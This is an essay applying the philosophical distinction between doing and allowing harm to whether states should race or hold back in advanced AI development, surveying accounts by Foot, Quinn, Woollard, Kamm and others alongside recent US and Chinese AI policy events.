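# Doing and Allowing Harm When States Race or Hold Back in AI

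## What is the question, and what argument raises it?

Moral philosophers distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. Someone who pushes a swimmer under water does harm. Someone who has a life preserver and does not throw it to a drowning swimmer allows harm, because he did not cause the danger but failed to stop it. Many people think the push is harder to justify, even though the swimmer dies either way.

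Philosophers usually discuss the distinction between doing and allowing harm as it applies to private individuals, but it also bears on a choice some governments now face, which is whether to hurry AI development or hold it back. A government that hurries may cause an accident that kills people in other countries. One that holds back may leave its own citizens exposed to a rival that did not. If hurrying counts as doing harm and holding back only as allowing it, then ordinary morality seems to require a state to hold back, perhaps even if its own people suffer considerably as a result. This is a strong conclusion, and several of the steps towards it are open to dispute.

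### Racing and restraint

Racing is state action that aims mainly to bring about advanced AI before a rival does, with some loss of safety. Restraint is a state's choice to slow, limit or stop its own advanced AI development, whether or not a rival does the same. Much AI policy, such as a ministry's purchase of diagnostic software for hospitals, is neither.

The definition of racing stays close to the one in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which argues against racing. The paper uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean systems that match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and can pursue complex goals on their own over long periods. On its account, a state races when its main aim in policy on the most advanced AI is to reach AGI first. Such a state gives priority to avoiding rules that would slow its own developers and to slowing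 its competitors. Racing reduces safety because it leaves less time for careful development and for society to adapt.

The wish to race for AGI usually rests on four beliefs: that AGI is feasible soon; that whoever alone controls it gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough for world domination; that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage; and that somebody else is already racing or soon will be. The common fear is that an authoritarian state will get the advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the resulting view as a prisoner's dilemma between two states. If neither races, each gets a payoff of 3; if both race, each gets 2; if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. (Only the order of the numbers matters.) Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of the 3 they would get if neither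 raced.

They think this picture is wrong. In their view, racing raises the risk of catastrophe for everyone including the winner, victory may not bring domination, and a state can influence whether its rival races at all. But their argument concerns national self-interest, and so does the payoff table, which includes payoffs only for the two players. An accident caused by either player could also kill a farmer in Peru or a nurse in Kenya. The table leaves out the moral question of what a racing state owes to people like them.

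### What governments have done so far

On paper, the United States has committed itself to racing. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in the title, and the drafters call it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). In 2024, a body that advises Congress on China had gone further and recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Even so, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not believe a race to AGI was under way when they wrote.

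In September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower AI development. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had come to think that safety work could no longer keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined the call, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, lists Google's leadership among the supporters of a coordinated slowdown. President Trump refused. Garekar attributes the refusal to Trump's view of AI as a contest with China that the United States must lead, and Financial Express reports that Trump dismissed the fear of an AI takeover as a "hoax".

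On September 29 Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that uses the administration's new official name for AI. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord is not a law and does not appoint a common auditor or set a method of testing. Trump described it as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The law firm also reports that on October 4 he created a Super Intelligence Force to keep the country in the lead, with a report on risks and opportunities to follow within 120 days.

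After their September summit, the US and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the talks to lead to notification of accidents, such as an unintended AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, but not to joint governance of the technology. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Days before that meeting, Washington had tightened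 its restrictions on China's access to AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The reported terms don't oblige either country to develop AI more slowly.

The American position has loosened a little since October. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections and take control in January, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sees as an opening for legislation that had largely stalled. Trump told CBS that he did not mind guardrails, as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). He also claimed that China has no guardrails, but Garekar observes that Beijing pursues its own AI governance.

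*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, argues that the size of the risk depends on choices by builders and governments, and proposes principles for a law. One of them would let the government halt a model too powerful to contain, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports. Anthropic meanwhile delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want such a stop for the most powerful systems, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes their bill to outlaw AI that humans cannot control.

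Most of these proposals are fairly easy to classify under the definitions. Anthropic's six-week delay is not restraint, since no state chose it. A government that used a power to halt training would be practising restraint, and the Casar-Sanders bill would be the clearest example. Trump's guardrails are harder to classify, because he accepts safety measures only as long as they don't give up the lead. His reason is common in arms races: "If we don't have it, China's going to have it." Amodei shares part of that reasoning, though he also calls building too fast reckless. Both men assume that a country that holds back alone exposes its people to countries that don't, and the moral argument for restraint has to answer that assumption.

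### Negative, positive and special duties

A negative duty is a duty not to harm people, and a positive duty is a duty to protect or aid them. Hosein's *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, a philosophical paper on how the distinction applies to governments, illustrates the difference with three cases. If I crush your toe with a mallet, I have harmed you. If a heavy jar is falling towards your toe and I could deflect it but do not, I have allowed the harm. I have also allowed it if someone else swings the mallet and I could have pushed him away but did not. The third case is the closest to a state's restraint in AI, where the feared harm comes from a rival state.

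Enabling is a disputed kind of case between doing and allowing, in which someone removes a barrier that would have stopped a harm. Suppose a life preserver is floating towards a drowning swimmer and I snatch it away. Some philosophers class this as doing harm, some as allowing it, and some as a third category.

Hosein argues that common morality gives negative duties more weight than positive ones. His main example is a case called Driver. Five people are drowning, and the only way to save them is to drive to the shore at once. A man who has fallen and broken his leg is lying on the only road, and driving over him would kill him. Most readers judge that one may not drive on, even though the five will die. If the duty to save and the duty not to kill had equal weight, saving five people would clearly justify killing one. Since it does not, the duty not to kill must weigh more, and by enough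 to outweigh five lives.

The priority of negative duties is the principle that, other things equal, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing an equal harm. It covers certain serious interests, such as life and bodily integrity, but not many other ways of setting someone back. A country that loses export earnings because a rival built better AI has suffered a loss, but probably not one the priority covers. The priority is also not absolute. Hosein argues, for example, that if not harming matters more than aiding, the benefits of torture would have to be larger to justify it than if the two mattered equally. This leaves open that large enough benefits could justify it.

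Hosein argues that doing harm and allowing it should be weighted differently because an agent must take special responsibility for what he himself does to people, as opposed to what befalls them or what others do to them, and because killing someone treats him worse than letting him die. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, reject this. Some call the distinction incoherent, while others grant that it exists but deny that it matters. Standard cost-benefit analysis also counts a death the state inflicts the same as a death it fails to prevent. Hosein replies mainly that the consequentialist view is controversial and clashes with intuition. That reply will not persuade anyone who would drive over the man in the road, so the argument for restraint is addressed to people who would stop the car.

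States also have special duties, which are duties toward particular people because of a relationship, like those of parents toward their children. An AI policy can hurt two groups of people. Compatriots are the citizens of the state making the choice, which has a special duty to protect them. Foreigners are everyone else, including the rival's citizens and people in countries with no part in the contest. The state has no comparable duty to protect foreigners, but it does have a duty not to harm them. When it decides whether to race, this negative duty to foreigners conflicts with its positive duty to compatriots, which citizenship strengthens.

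### The argument for holding back

With these terms the case against racing takes only a few lines:

1. A state that races does harm to foreigners.
2. A state that holds back only allows harm to its compatriots.
3. Doing harm is harder to justify than allowing an equal harm.
4. So a state should hold back, unless much more is at stake for its own citizens.

Premises 1 and 2 both presuppose some way of telling doing from allowing, but the tests philosophers have offered do not always agree. Premise 1 faces further difficulties. Private companies build most advanced AI, so the companies may do the harm while the state merely allows it. If racing kills nobody, the state has still imposed a risk, but it is not obvious that imposing a risk on someone harms him. If the rival started the race or would have raced anyway, it is unclear how much danger the state has added. The answer depends on the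 baseline, the course of events against which one judges whether a choice caused a harm or only permitted it.

Premise 2 is less secure than it looks. A government takes responsibility for defending its citizens and maintains the means to do so. If a lead in AI is part of that defence, giving it up might be more like taking away a life preserver than failing to throw one.

Premise 3 may not hold for governments. Legal theorists such as Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule think it does not, whether or not it holds for private persons. Even if the priority does hold for states, their special duties might mean that protecting a compatriot comes before sparing a foreigner. Step 4 is open to all of these doubts, and its phrase "much more" is vague. It also assumes that racing and restraint are the only options, although a state can negotiate while doing either. Statesmen and philosophers debated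 a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb and later about nuclear disarmament, and their debate can be used to test the reasoning as a whole.

Even if one of the premises fails, racing might still be wrong because it would kill more people than restraint would, or because it would not protect anybody. But the distinction between doing and allowing harm would no longer be part of the case against racing.

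### An invented example

Invented numbers can show how the argument works. Suppose that racing adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills a million foreigners. Multiplying the chance by the deaths gives 1,000 expected deaths abroad. Suppose also that restraint adds a 1 in 200 chance that the rival attacks and kills a million compatriots, which gives 5,000 expected deaths at home.

If all deaths count alike, the state should race, since 1,000 is less than 5,000. Now suppose one death that the state brings about counts for as much as *w* deaths that it allows. Racing then counts as 1,000 × *w* deaths and restraint as 5,000, so holding back is better whenever *w* is greater than 5. Driver has the same five-to-one ratio, so someone who would not run over the one man to reach the five, and who accepts premises 1 and 2, has reason to favour restraint on these figures. If the chance of an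 attack rises to 1 in 20, the expected deaths at home rise to 50,000 and *w* has to exceed 50. A person's judgment about Driver doesn't settle that case, because someone can refuse to kill one to save five and still be willing to kill one to save fifty. Using a single multiplier is also a simplification, since many who believe in the priority think of it as a barrier that holds until the stakes pass some threshold.

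The case also differs from Driver. The man on the road is certain to die if the car goes on, whereas the accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, so each person abroad faces only a small ex ante risk, meaning a chance of harm judged before the outcome is known. Real accidents would not harm only people abroad. Several of the dangers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list, including a takeover by uncontrolled AI systems, would affect the racing state's own citizens too, which would weaken the case for racing even without the distinction between doing and allowing harm.

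The example also assumes that losing the race would harm citizens. Otherwise the state would have no protective reason to race that could be weighed against the 1,000 deaths abroad. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to reach AGI could dominate the others. If they are right, 1 in 200 may be far too high. At any figure below 1 in 1,000, restraint would lead to fewer expected deaths than racing, so even someone who sees no difference between doing harm and allowing it would have reason to prefer restraint.

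## How do philosophers tell doing harm from allowing it?

The argument for holding back assumes that a state does harm when it races and only allows harm when it doesn't. Ordinary speech marks the difference well enough in easy cases, such as the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's example of felling a tree and letting it fall. Since the 1960s philosophers have tried to define the difference. Their definitions mostly agree about simple killings and failures to rescue, but not about cases in which someone removes a barrier that was protecting another person.

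In the survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, the philosopher Fiona Woollard tests the main definitions on a pair of cases. A mountain rescuer is taking two severely injured men to hospital when he sees a third man, Charlie, trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If he stops to free Charlie, his two passengers will die. It seems he may drive on. In the second version the boulder blocks the road, and he can reach the hospital in time only by pushing it onto Charlie. It seems he may not push it, although again one man would die and two would live. Anyone who defends the priority of negative duties has to explain what separates the two versions and why it should matter when lives are at stake.

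### Two similar distinctions

A person can do harm without performing an action. *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Philippa Foot, 1967), which opened the modern debate, gives the example of an actor who fails to turn up for a performance. He spoils the evening without performing any action, and it would be odd to say that he merely allowed it to be spoiled.

Doing harm is also different from intending it. Someone who lets a child drown in order to inherit his fortune intends the death but only allows it. Conversely, people can do harm without intending it. Foot recalls merchants who sold cooking oil that they knew to be poisonous. They did not intend the deaths, but they would still count as murderers, both morally and legally. Likewise, a government that races does not want anyone abroad to die, but that doesn't show that it would merely be allowing the deaths.

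### Foot on harmful sequences

Foot starts from the thought that a harm comes at the end of a sequence of events. What matters is how the agent, meaning the person who acts or fails to act, is related to that sequence. Her 1967 article describes two ways of allowing harm, and later essays fill in the rest of the scheme, which has four parts. A boulder rolling towards someone can illustrate them:

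- Initiating: the agent pushes the boulder down the hill.
- Sustaining: the boulder is coming to rest and the agent gives it another push.
- Enabling: the agent drags away a log that would have stopped it.
- Forbearing to prevent: the agent could roll a log into its path and does not.

Initiating or sustaining a harmful sequence counts as doing harm, and enabling one or forbearing to prevent it counts as allowing harm. Woollard suggests in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (2008) that an actor who stays away from a performance also fits this scheme, because he initiates a very short sequence that ends in the performance being spoiled.

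The scheme is hard to apply to cases in which nobody seems to be in danger until the agent leaves. Warren Quinn, one of Foot's main critics, imagined a man who regularly refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace before it runs out. One day he rushes off to save some friends, and the neighbour dies of cold. He has let the neighbour die, but it sounds wrong to say that a deadly sequence was already under way when he left. Woollard answers in her survey that what matters is whether the sequence is independent of the agent in the right way, not when it begins. If so, a state that gave up AI development ten years before a rival attacked might still only have allowed the attack.

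Woollard admits that Foot never says what the right kind of independence is. Independence can't mean that the harm would have happened whatever the agent did, because an agent who allows a harm could usually have prevented it.

### Quinn on the most direct contribution

Quinn's *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989) relies instead on the difference between action and inaction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Quinn holds that an agent does harm if the agent's most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if that contribution is an inaction. An agent often contributes in more than one way. One contribution is more direct than a second if the second explains the harm only by explaining the first.

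The rescuer who drives past Charlie allows him to die. Driving is an action, but it explains Charlie's death only because it explains why the rescuer did not stop, so his most direct contribution is the failure to stop. When he pushes the boulder, his most direct contribution is the push itself, so he does harm.

Quinn adds an exception for objects that act on the agent's behalf. Suppose you are on a train, going to save some people from drowning, and you see someone tied to the track. You could stop the train, but you let it continue because you want to reach the people drowning. Quinn thinks that you kill the person on the track. If you had some other reason for not stopping the train, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, you would only have let that person die. On this view, if a state could switch off its own dangerous AI system but leaves it running because it wants the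 results, the state does the harm that follows, even if no official takes any action.

Bennett complained that Quinn never explains what an action is. Without that explanation, Quinn's test works only for people who can already recognise an action. Pushing a boulder is obviously an action and failing to help is obviously not, but one could also describe the push as a failure to leave the boulder where it was.

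### Bennett on the ways of avoiding harm

Bennett tries to do without that prior knowledge in his own proposal. An agent is "positively relevant" to a harm, roughly what others call doing it, if most of the ways he could have behaved at the time would have avoided it. If most of them would have led to it anyway, he is "negatively relevant". Someone who kills a slug by pouring salt on it is positively relevant, because almost anything else he might have done would have spared it. Someone who doesn't move a slug off the road before a car kills it is negatively relevant, because almost anything else he might have done would also have left it there.

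Quinn gave two counterexamples to Bennett's test, both about a man called Henry. In one, unless Henry moves in some way, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill. In the other, a motion detector will set off the bomb if Henry moves at all. The test implies that Henry does harm by sitting still in the dust case and merely allows it by waving an arm in front of the detector. Most people would say the opposite. Bennett replied that people wrongly assume keeping still can never be a way of doing harm, because it is so rarely the only way to bring about a disaster. They would see that it can if Henry were sitting on Bill's chest while Bill suffocated.

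Bennett's test also has difficulty with killings in which a second killer stands ready. It is awkward to apply to a state as well, because Bennett counts the ways a person could move his body, and a state has no body. One would have to count the policies open to the state instead, and the result could depend on how finely one divided them.

### Woollard on unbroken chains

Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, goes back to Foot's sequences and tries to say when an agent's behaviour is part of one. She calls a fact substantial if it is suited to be a link in a sequence. For example, it is a substantial fact that a boulder rolled down a hill, while the absence of a wall in its way is normally just a background condition. In general, positive facts are substantial and negative ones are not. An agent does harm if an unbroken chain of substantial facts runs from his behaviour to the victim,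 and merely allows harm if the chain has a gap.

In her examples, a snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to hospital immediately. If he clears the road by pushing a boulder onto Victor, the chain is complete and he does harm. In the other case, the boulder is already rolling toward Victor, and Bob could stop it by putting his car in the way but drives to hospital instead. The only relevant fact about Bob is then that he didn't put the car there. That fact is negative, so he allows the harm.

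Now suppose that Bob's car is already in the boulder's path and he drives it away. This time he has acted, but his action affects Victor only by leaving an empty space where the car was. Woollard concludes that this breaks the chain, so Bob still only allows the harm. If the car is Victor's, she counts the empty space as a link in the chain, because Victor has lost protection that belonged to him. Bob then does harm by taking the car.

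Whether removing a barrier does harm or allows it therefore depends partly on who owns the barrier. Woollard answers the objection that a test for doing harm should leave out property by arguing that our judgments about ordinary cases depend on it. In one example, your accountant is about to sign away a tenth of your income by mistake, which would save people in a poor village. If you stop him, you allow their deaths, but if the money were theirs, you would be doing harm. The answer is less clear for a state, because its money comes from the citizens it protects.

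Woollard's book-length version of the account makes an exception for negative facts that contradict what people normally take for granted. The exception explains why someone who sucks the oxygen out of an occupied room does harm, although the victim dies of an absence. Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, objects that people in a war zone where weapons that use up the oxygen are common would no longer take oxygen for granted. The account would then wrongly imply that a soldier who set off such a weapon merely allowed the deaths. Blair adds that even a stabbing kills through an absence, since the victim dies because blood no longer reaches the brain. These examples show that the exception needs work, though not that the idea of a chain is useless. AI-driven attacks on foreign networks would still count as doing harm even if they became routine.

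### Enabling as a third category

The accounts disagree most sharply about cases where someone removes a barrier to harm. If a person jumps from a burning building towards a net and an enemy whips the net away, that looks like killing. But if a doctor takes one patient off a respirator to save five others who need it, many philosophers think the doctor lets that patient die.

On the usual reading, Foot's scheme classifies both cases as enabling and therefore as allowing, while Quinn and Bennett treat both as doing. Samuel Rickless defends the usual reading of Foot by arguing that the enemy's malice distorts our judgment about the net. Others, including Woollard and Jeff McMahan, treat one case as doing and the other as allowing. McMahan bases this partly on who provided the barrier.

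Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland argue that enabling harm is distinct from both doing and allowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that someone who enables harm has performed a relevant action, unlike someone who allows it, but that a complete causal process connects the action to the harm only when someone does harm. They think people can be morally required to sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid merely allowing it. They also took part in survey research that, they say, shows ordinary people treat enabling as a separate category.

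Cushman and colleagues reported in 2008 that people's moral approval or disapproval of conduct affects whether they call it doing or allowing. This is a reason for caution about AI policy, where someone who already disapproves of racing may be quicker to call it doing harm. Colombo (2018), in *The Doing/Allowing Distinction*, argues that the distinction matters morally, but that in some cases there is no fact about whether something is doing or allowing, because the answer depends partly on what people expect of one another.

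### Why doing harm might be harder to justify

Foot appeals to rights, arguing that people have negative rights against interference and positive rights to aid, and that negative rights are generally stronger. Most people in rich countries let strangers abroad starve, and she thinks there is surely something wrong with them for it, but sending those strangers poisoned food would be morally different. She thinks the difference holds even when the duty to help is strictest, since a parent may not commit murder to feed starving children. If she is right, a government's strict duty to protect its own people does not by itself justify killing foreigners.

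Quinn tried to explain why negative rights should be stronger than positive ones. If killing the man lying on the road in Driver weighed the same as letting others die, his refusal to be run over would never make a difference. Whether the driver could run him over would depend only on whether the people at the shore stood to lose more than he did. He would have no real say over what happened to his body, which would seem, in Quinn's phrase, "to belong to the human community". For his body to be his, his say has to be able to outweigh the greater needs of others.

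This reason carries over to states without much difficulty because it concerns the victim, who has the same body whether a neighbour or a foreign government endangers it. Frances Kamm similarly argues that reasons based on the victim's status apply to a self-driving car as much as to a human driver, but that reasons based on the agent's personal point of view may not.

Frances Howard-Snyder noticed a gap in Quinn's argument. The argument shows that people need some rights that can outweigh the needs of others, but not that these must be rights against being harmed. One could accept it and give priority to rights over the upper half of the body instead. Woollard's account of imposition is meant to fill this gap. Someone who does harm intrudes on what belongs to the victim, which Woollard calls causal imposition. Under a duty to prevent harm, the victim's needs intrude on what belongs to the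 agent, which she calls normative imposition.

Woollard argues that for anything to belong to people, they need protection both from harm by others and from demands to prevent harm to others. Your body would not really be yours if others were free to damage it whenever that did enough good. But if others had to prevent every harm to your body, they would lose the free use of their own. Giving duties not to harm priority over duties to help provides both protections, because it forbids others to harm you and permits you not to help when helping would demand too much of you. Neither protection is absolute, so you may have to drive a stranger to hospital even if the trip damages your car.

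Woollard's argument supports a state's duty not to endanger foreigners better than it supports a permission to leave its own citizens unprotected. Foreigners have as strong a claim against causal imposition by a government as by anyone else. The permission to allow harm is harder to apply to a state, because it protects an agent's control over his own body and belongings. A state has no body, and what it spends comes from its citizens. If foreigners ask for help, citizens can object that other people's needs are intruding on what is theirs. But if citizens ask for protection from a rival's AI, they are asking the state to use their own resources, and the state has no private life for them to intrude on. At most, taxpayers who feel safe might object to paying to protect those who don't.

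Kamm gives a different reason. When an agent lets someone die, the victim loses only life he would have had with the agent's help, and saving him would have meant interfering with the agent. A victim has a stronger claim to what he has independently of the agent than to what the agent would have to give him. The same reasoning applies between a state and foreigners as between individuals, since the foreigners a racing state might kill do not depend on its help to stay alive.

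It is less convincing for compatriots. Someone who dies in a rival's attack has lost protection that his own state would have supplied, but he helped pay for that protection, and requiring a state to defend its citizens hardly counts as interfering with the state.

### The driver and the judge

The priority of negative duties does not help when every option does harm. In Foot's best-known example, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and whoever is on the track he takes will die. Foot compares him with a judge facing rioters who will kill five hostages unless he finds a culprit. The judge can satisfy them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Each can act so that one person dies instead of five, but it seems that the driver should steer towards the one man and that the judge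 must not frame anybody.

Foot explains the difference by the duties involved. The driver has a negative duty to the five and another to the one. He cannot meet both, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge has a positive duty to rescue the hostages, but his negative duty not to kill the innocent man is stricter. Foot concludes that if a tyrant threatens to torture five people unless we torture one, we may refuse, because our duty not to inflict an injury is stricter than our duty to stop others from inflicting one.

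Judith Jarvis Thomson later made the example harder by replacing the driver with a bystander. The bystander will kill nobody if he leaves the tram alone, so he has to choose between killing one person and letting five die. Most people still think he may turn the tram, though Thomson eventually decided that he may not. Kamm observes that even this case does not show that killing and letting die are equivalent, because if there were five people on each track, everyone would think it mattered whether he turned the tram.

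States could be in either position. If a government's own AI systems are already out of control and it can only choose whom they will hurt, it is like the driver and should limit the damage. But a government that considers releasing a dangerous system to save its citizens from a rival is more like the judge, and saving more lives at home does not automatically justify the release.

### Rachels, Kagan and Bennett against the distinction

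James Rachels (1975) compared two men who want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Rachels thinks Smith is no worse than Jones, although Smith killed the boy and Jones let him die. He concludes that killing is not in itself worse than letting die, and that if most killings are worse than most failures to save, other factors must explain it.

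Some philosophers deny that Smith and Jones are morally on a par. Kamm thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if that would bring the boy back to life. Shelly Kagan, like Rachels, rejects the distinction between doing and allowing harm, but he objects to Rachels's inference. Rachels has to assume that a factor that matters in one case makes a difference in every case, as though the moral status of an act were the sum of separate contributions, and Kagan sees no reason to think it is. Smith and Jones are both so wicked that their wickedness may well hide a difference that would show up in other cases.

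Quinn's reply is the most useful for judging states. On his view, the priority of negative duties concerns what it takes to justify an act, not how much blame an unjustified act deserves. Your right to keep the police out of your home is easier to override than your right to keep out an ordinary citizen, but an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse. Similarly, killing may need a stronger justification than letting die even if the two are equally bad when unjustified. A government that let its citizens die for no good reason could therefore deserve as much blame as one that killed foreigners, and this would not affect the argument for holding back.

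Kagan argues that no definition draws the line in the right place. On one definition, an agent allows a harm if it would have happened even if he had never existed, and otherwise does it. Kagan imagines a king who refuses food to his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance and starves. Without the king, the brother would have had the throne and plenty to eat, so this definition implies that the king killed him, although the king clearly only let him die. On another definition, an agent does harm if the harm would not have happened had he behaved differently. But this counts every failure to save someone as doing harm, which removes the distinction.

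Woollard replies in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* that such tests wrongly assume that an agent who does or allows a harm must make the difference to whether it happens. One can drop that assumption and still distinguish doing from allowing, and her account of chains is meant to do this.

Bennett thinks his definition roughly captures the distinction but that the distinction has no moral weight, since it seems irrelevant whether a harm could have come about in many ways or in few. He suggests that killing strikes people as worse than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid, and that when the two are equally hard to avoid, neither is worse.

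Woollard disagrees, arguing that the number of ways a person can comply with a duty matters morally. A duty that rules out a few specific acts leaves a person free to do almost anything else, but a duty to bring about one specific result puts him at someone else's disposal. This argument supports the distinction for people, who need that freedom, but it is weaker for a government, whose job includes bringing about specific results such as the safety of its citizens.

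### Two simple cases for a state

In one case, a state laboratory releases an AI system that makes drug pumps in foreign hospitals deliver lethal doses. In the other, the state never builds such a system, a rival attacks with its own, and citizens die whom a domestic system would have saved. The table treats the released system as a tool of the state, because Woollard's chains don't normally run through another agent's independent will. It also treats Bennett's test as a count of the policies open to the state.

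The accounts agree about these two cases, but they disagree if the first is changed slightly. If the system switched off ventilators instead of altering drug pumps, it would remove a barrier between the patients and an illness they already had. On the usual reading of Foot, the state would then have enabled the deaths, which counts as allowing them. Quinn and Bennett would call it doing harm. Woollard would too, because the hospital provided the ventilators for the patients. Barry and Øverland would probably call it enabling, which they give a moral weight between doing and allowing.

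| Account | What decides the matter | A state laboratory releases the system | The state never builds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot | How the agent is related to the harmful sequence | The state initiates the sequence: doing | The state forbears to prevent the rival's attack: allowing |
| Quinn | Whether the agent's most direct contribution is an action | It is the release, an action: doing | It is the failure to build, an inaction: allowing |
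| Bennett | Whether most ways of behaving would have avoided the harm | Most policies would have avoided it: doing | Most policies would not have avoided it: allowing, with no moral difference from doing |
| Woollard | Whether a chain of substantial facts reaches the victim | Release, intrusion and overdose form a complete chain: doing | The chain breaks where the defensive system is missing: allowing |
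| Kamm | Whether the victim loses only what the agent's help would have given him | Patients lose lives that they had without this state's help: killing | Citizens lose only what their state's protection would have given them: letting die |
| Barry and Øverland | Whether there is a relevant action and a complete causal process | There are both: doing, the hardest to justify | There is no relevant action: allowing, the easiest to justify |

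## Does the distinction apply to states at all?

Philosophers built their tests for doing and allowing harm around individual people, such as a mountain rescuer or a man who pours salt on a slug. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, the legal scholars Sunstein and Vermeule (2005) argue that governments are so different from individuals that the distinction between acting and failing to act does not work for them. Their subject is the death penalty, but they expect the argument to hold for regulation generally. If it holds for AI, it weakens the case for restraint even before anyone estimates the risks.

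### Two packages of policy

Suppose that each execution prevents about eighteen murders. Many opponents of the death penalty would still reject it, arguing that an execution is a killing by the state, whereas a murder it would have deterred is only something the state failed to prevent. Sunstein and Vermeule think this reasoning is wrong to treat the government as a bystander, because it never is one.

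They imagine officials who must choose between two ways of reducing murder. Package A contains ordinary imprisonment, life without parole and programmes to keep released prisoners from reoffending. Package B adds the death penalty. If the death penalty deters murder, as supposed, officials who choose A know that more people will die. Some policy on crime will be in force either way, so choosing A is as much an intentional action as choosing B, even if it only means leaving old laws in place. Officials are therefore always choosing between actions.

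Governments also grant permissions when they seem to stand aside. If a homeowner sues a factory over its smoke and the court refuses to help, the court has given the factory a right to pollute. Murder is less clear-cut, since the state forbids it under both packages, but Sunstein and Vermeule think that a weakly enforced ban comes close to a permission. In their extreme case, a state hardly punishes people who murder African-Americans, and there is little difference between authorising those murders and failing to prevent them. They also imagine an absolute monarch who wrote all the laws on homicide and self-defence. When her subjects kill one another, she claims a private person's freedom not to get involved. The claim is farcical, because her laws helped to determine how often people kill.

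The figure of eighteen lives saved per execution comes from a study of 3,054 American counties between 1977 and 1996. Other studies that Sunstein and Vermeule cite put the number at fourteen or five. One found that the whole national effect came from six states, and that in thirteen others executions seemed to raise the murder rate. A critic showed that the evidence in one data set became much weaker once he left out Texas. Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, calls the studies "highly suspect". Sunstein and Vermeule assume the deterrent effect in order to address the moral question, without claiming to have settled whether the effect exists. Anyone who would oppose executions even if each one saved eighteen people still has to answer their argument.

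### What officials cannot plead

Sunstein and Vermeule argue that even if a government can omit to act, the usual reasons for judging omissions more leniently do not apply to officials. People who injure others tend to have worse characters than people who fail to help, but an official's character has little bearing on whether a policy is right. Private people would lose much of their freedom if they had to help everyone in need, but officials lose none when citizens ask them to act against rape or deaths at work. Tracing the effects of every private failure to help might also overwhelm the legal system, particularly since someone who neglects a stranger may be busy looking after his children. Sunstein and Vermeule see no similar reason to judge a wrongful refusal to enforce the Clean Air Act more leniently than a wrongful prosecution under it.

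The point about freedom is the hardest of these to answer, and it is where Woollard's defence of the permission to allow harm fits states least well. If citizens ask a defence minister to guard against a rival's AI, he can't justify refusing by saying that he has his own life to lead.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin had already argued that public office changes the moral standard. Goodin (1995) argues that utilitarianism suits public officials because it is calculating and impersonal, though these same traits may make it unfit as a guide to private life. A review published by the Independent Institute explains that, for Goodin, officials properly deal in aggregates and averages but may not do whatever they like. Their role obliges them to "dirty their hands", meaning to make hard choices for the public good that would be wrong for a private person. *Public Service Utilitarianism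 as a Role Responsibility* (Goodin 1998) extends this responsibility to citizens and voters when they act in a public capacity.

Much then depends on whose losses the aggregate includes. An official who adds up only his compatriots' gains and losses will give no weight to deaths from an accident in Peru. Utilitarians have traditionally counted everyone, so an official who followed them would give those deaths full weight. Murakami (2025), in *ロバート・グッディンの功利主義的責任論* ("Robert Goodin's Utilitarian Theory of Responsibility"), gives some support to the wider count by connecting the way Goodin assigns responsibilities with people's vulnerability. If responsibility depends on vulnerability, it is not obvious why a state's responsibility should stop at its border when its AI systems can hurt people on both sides.

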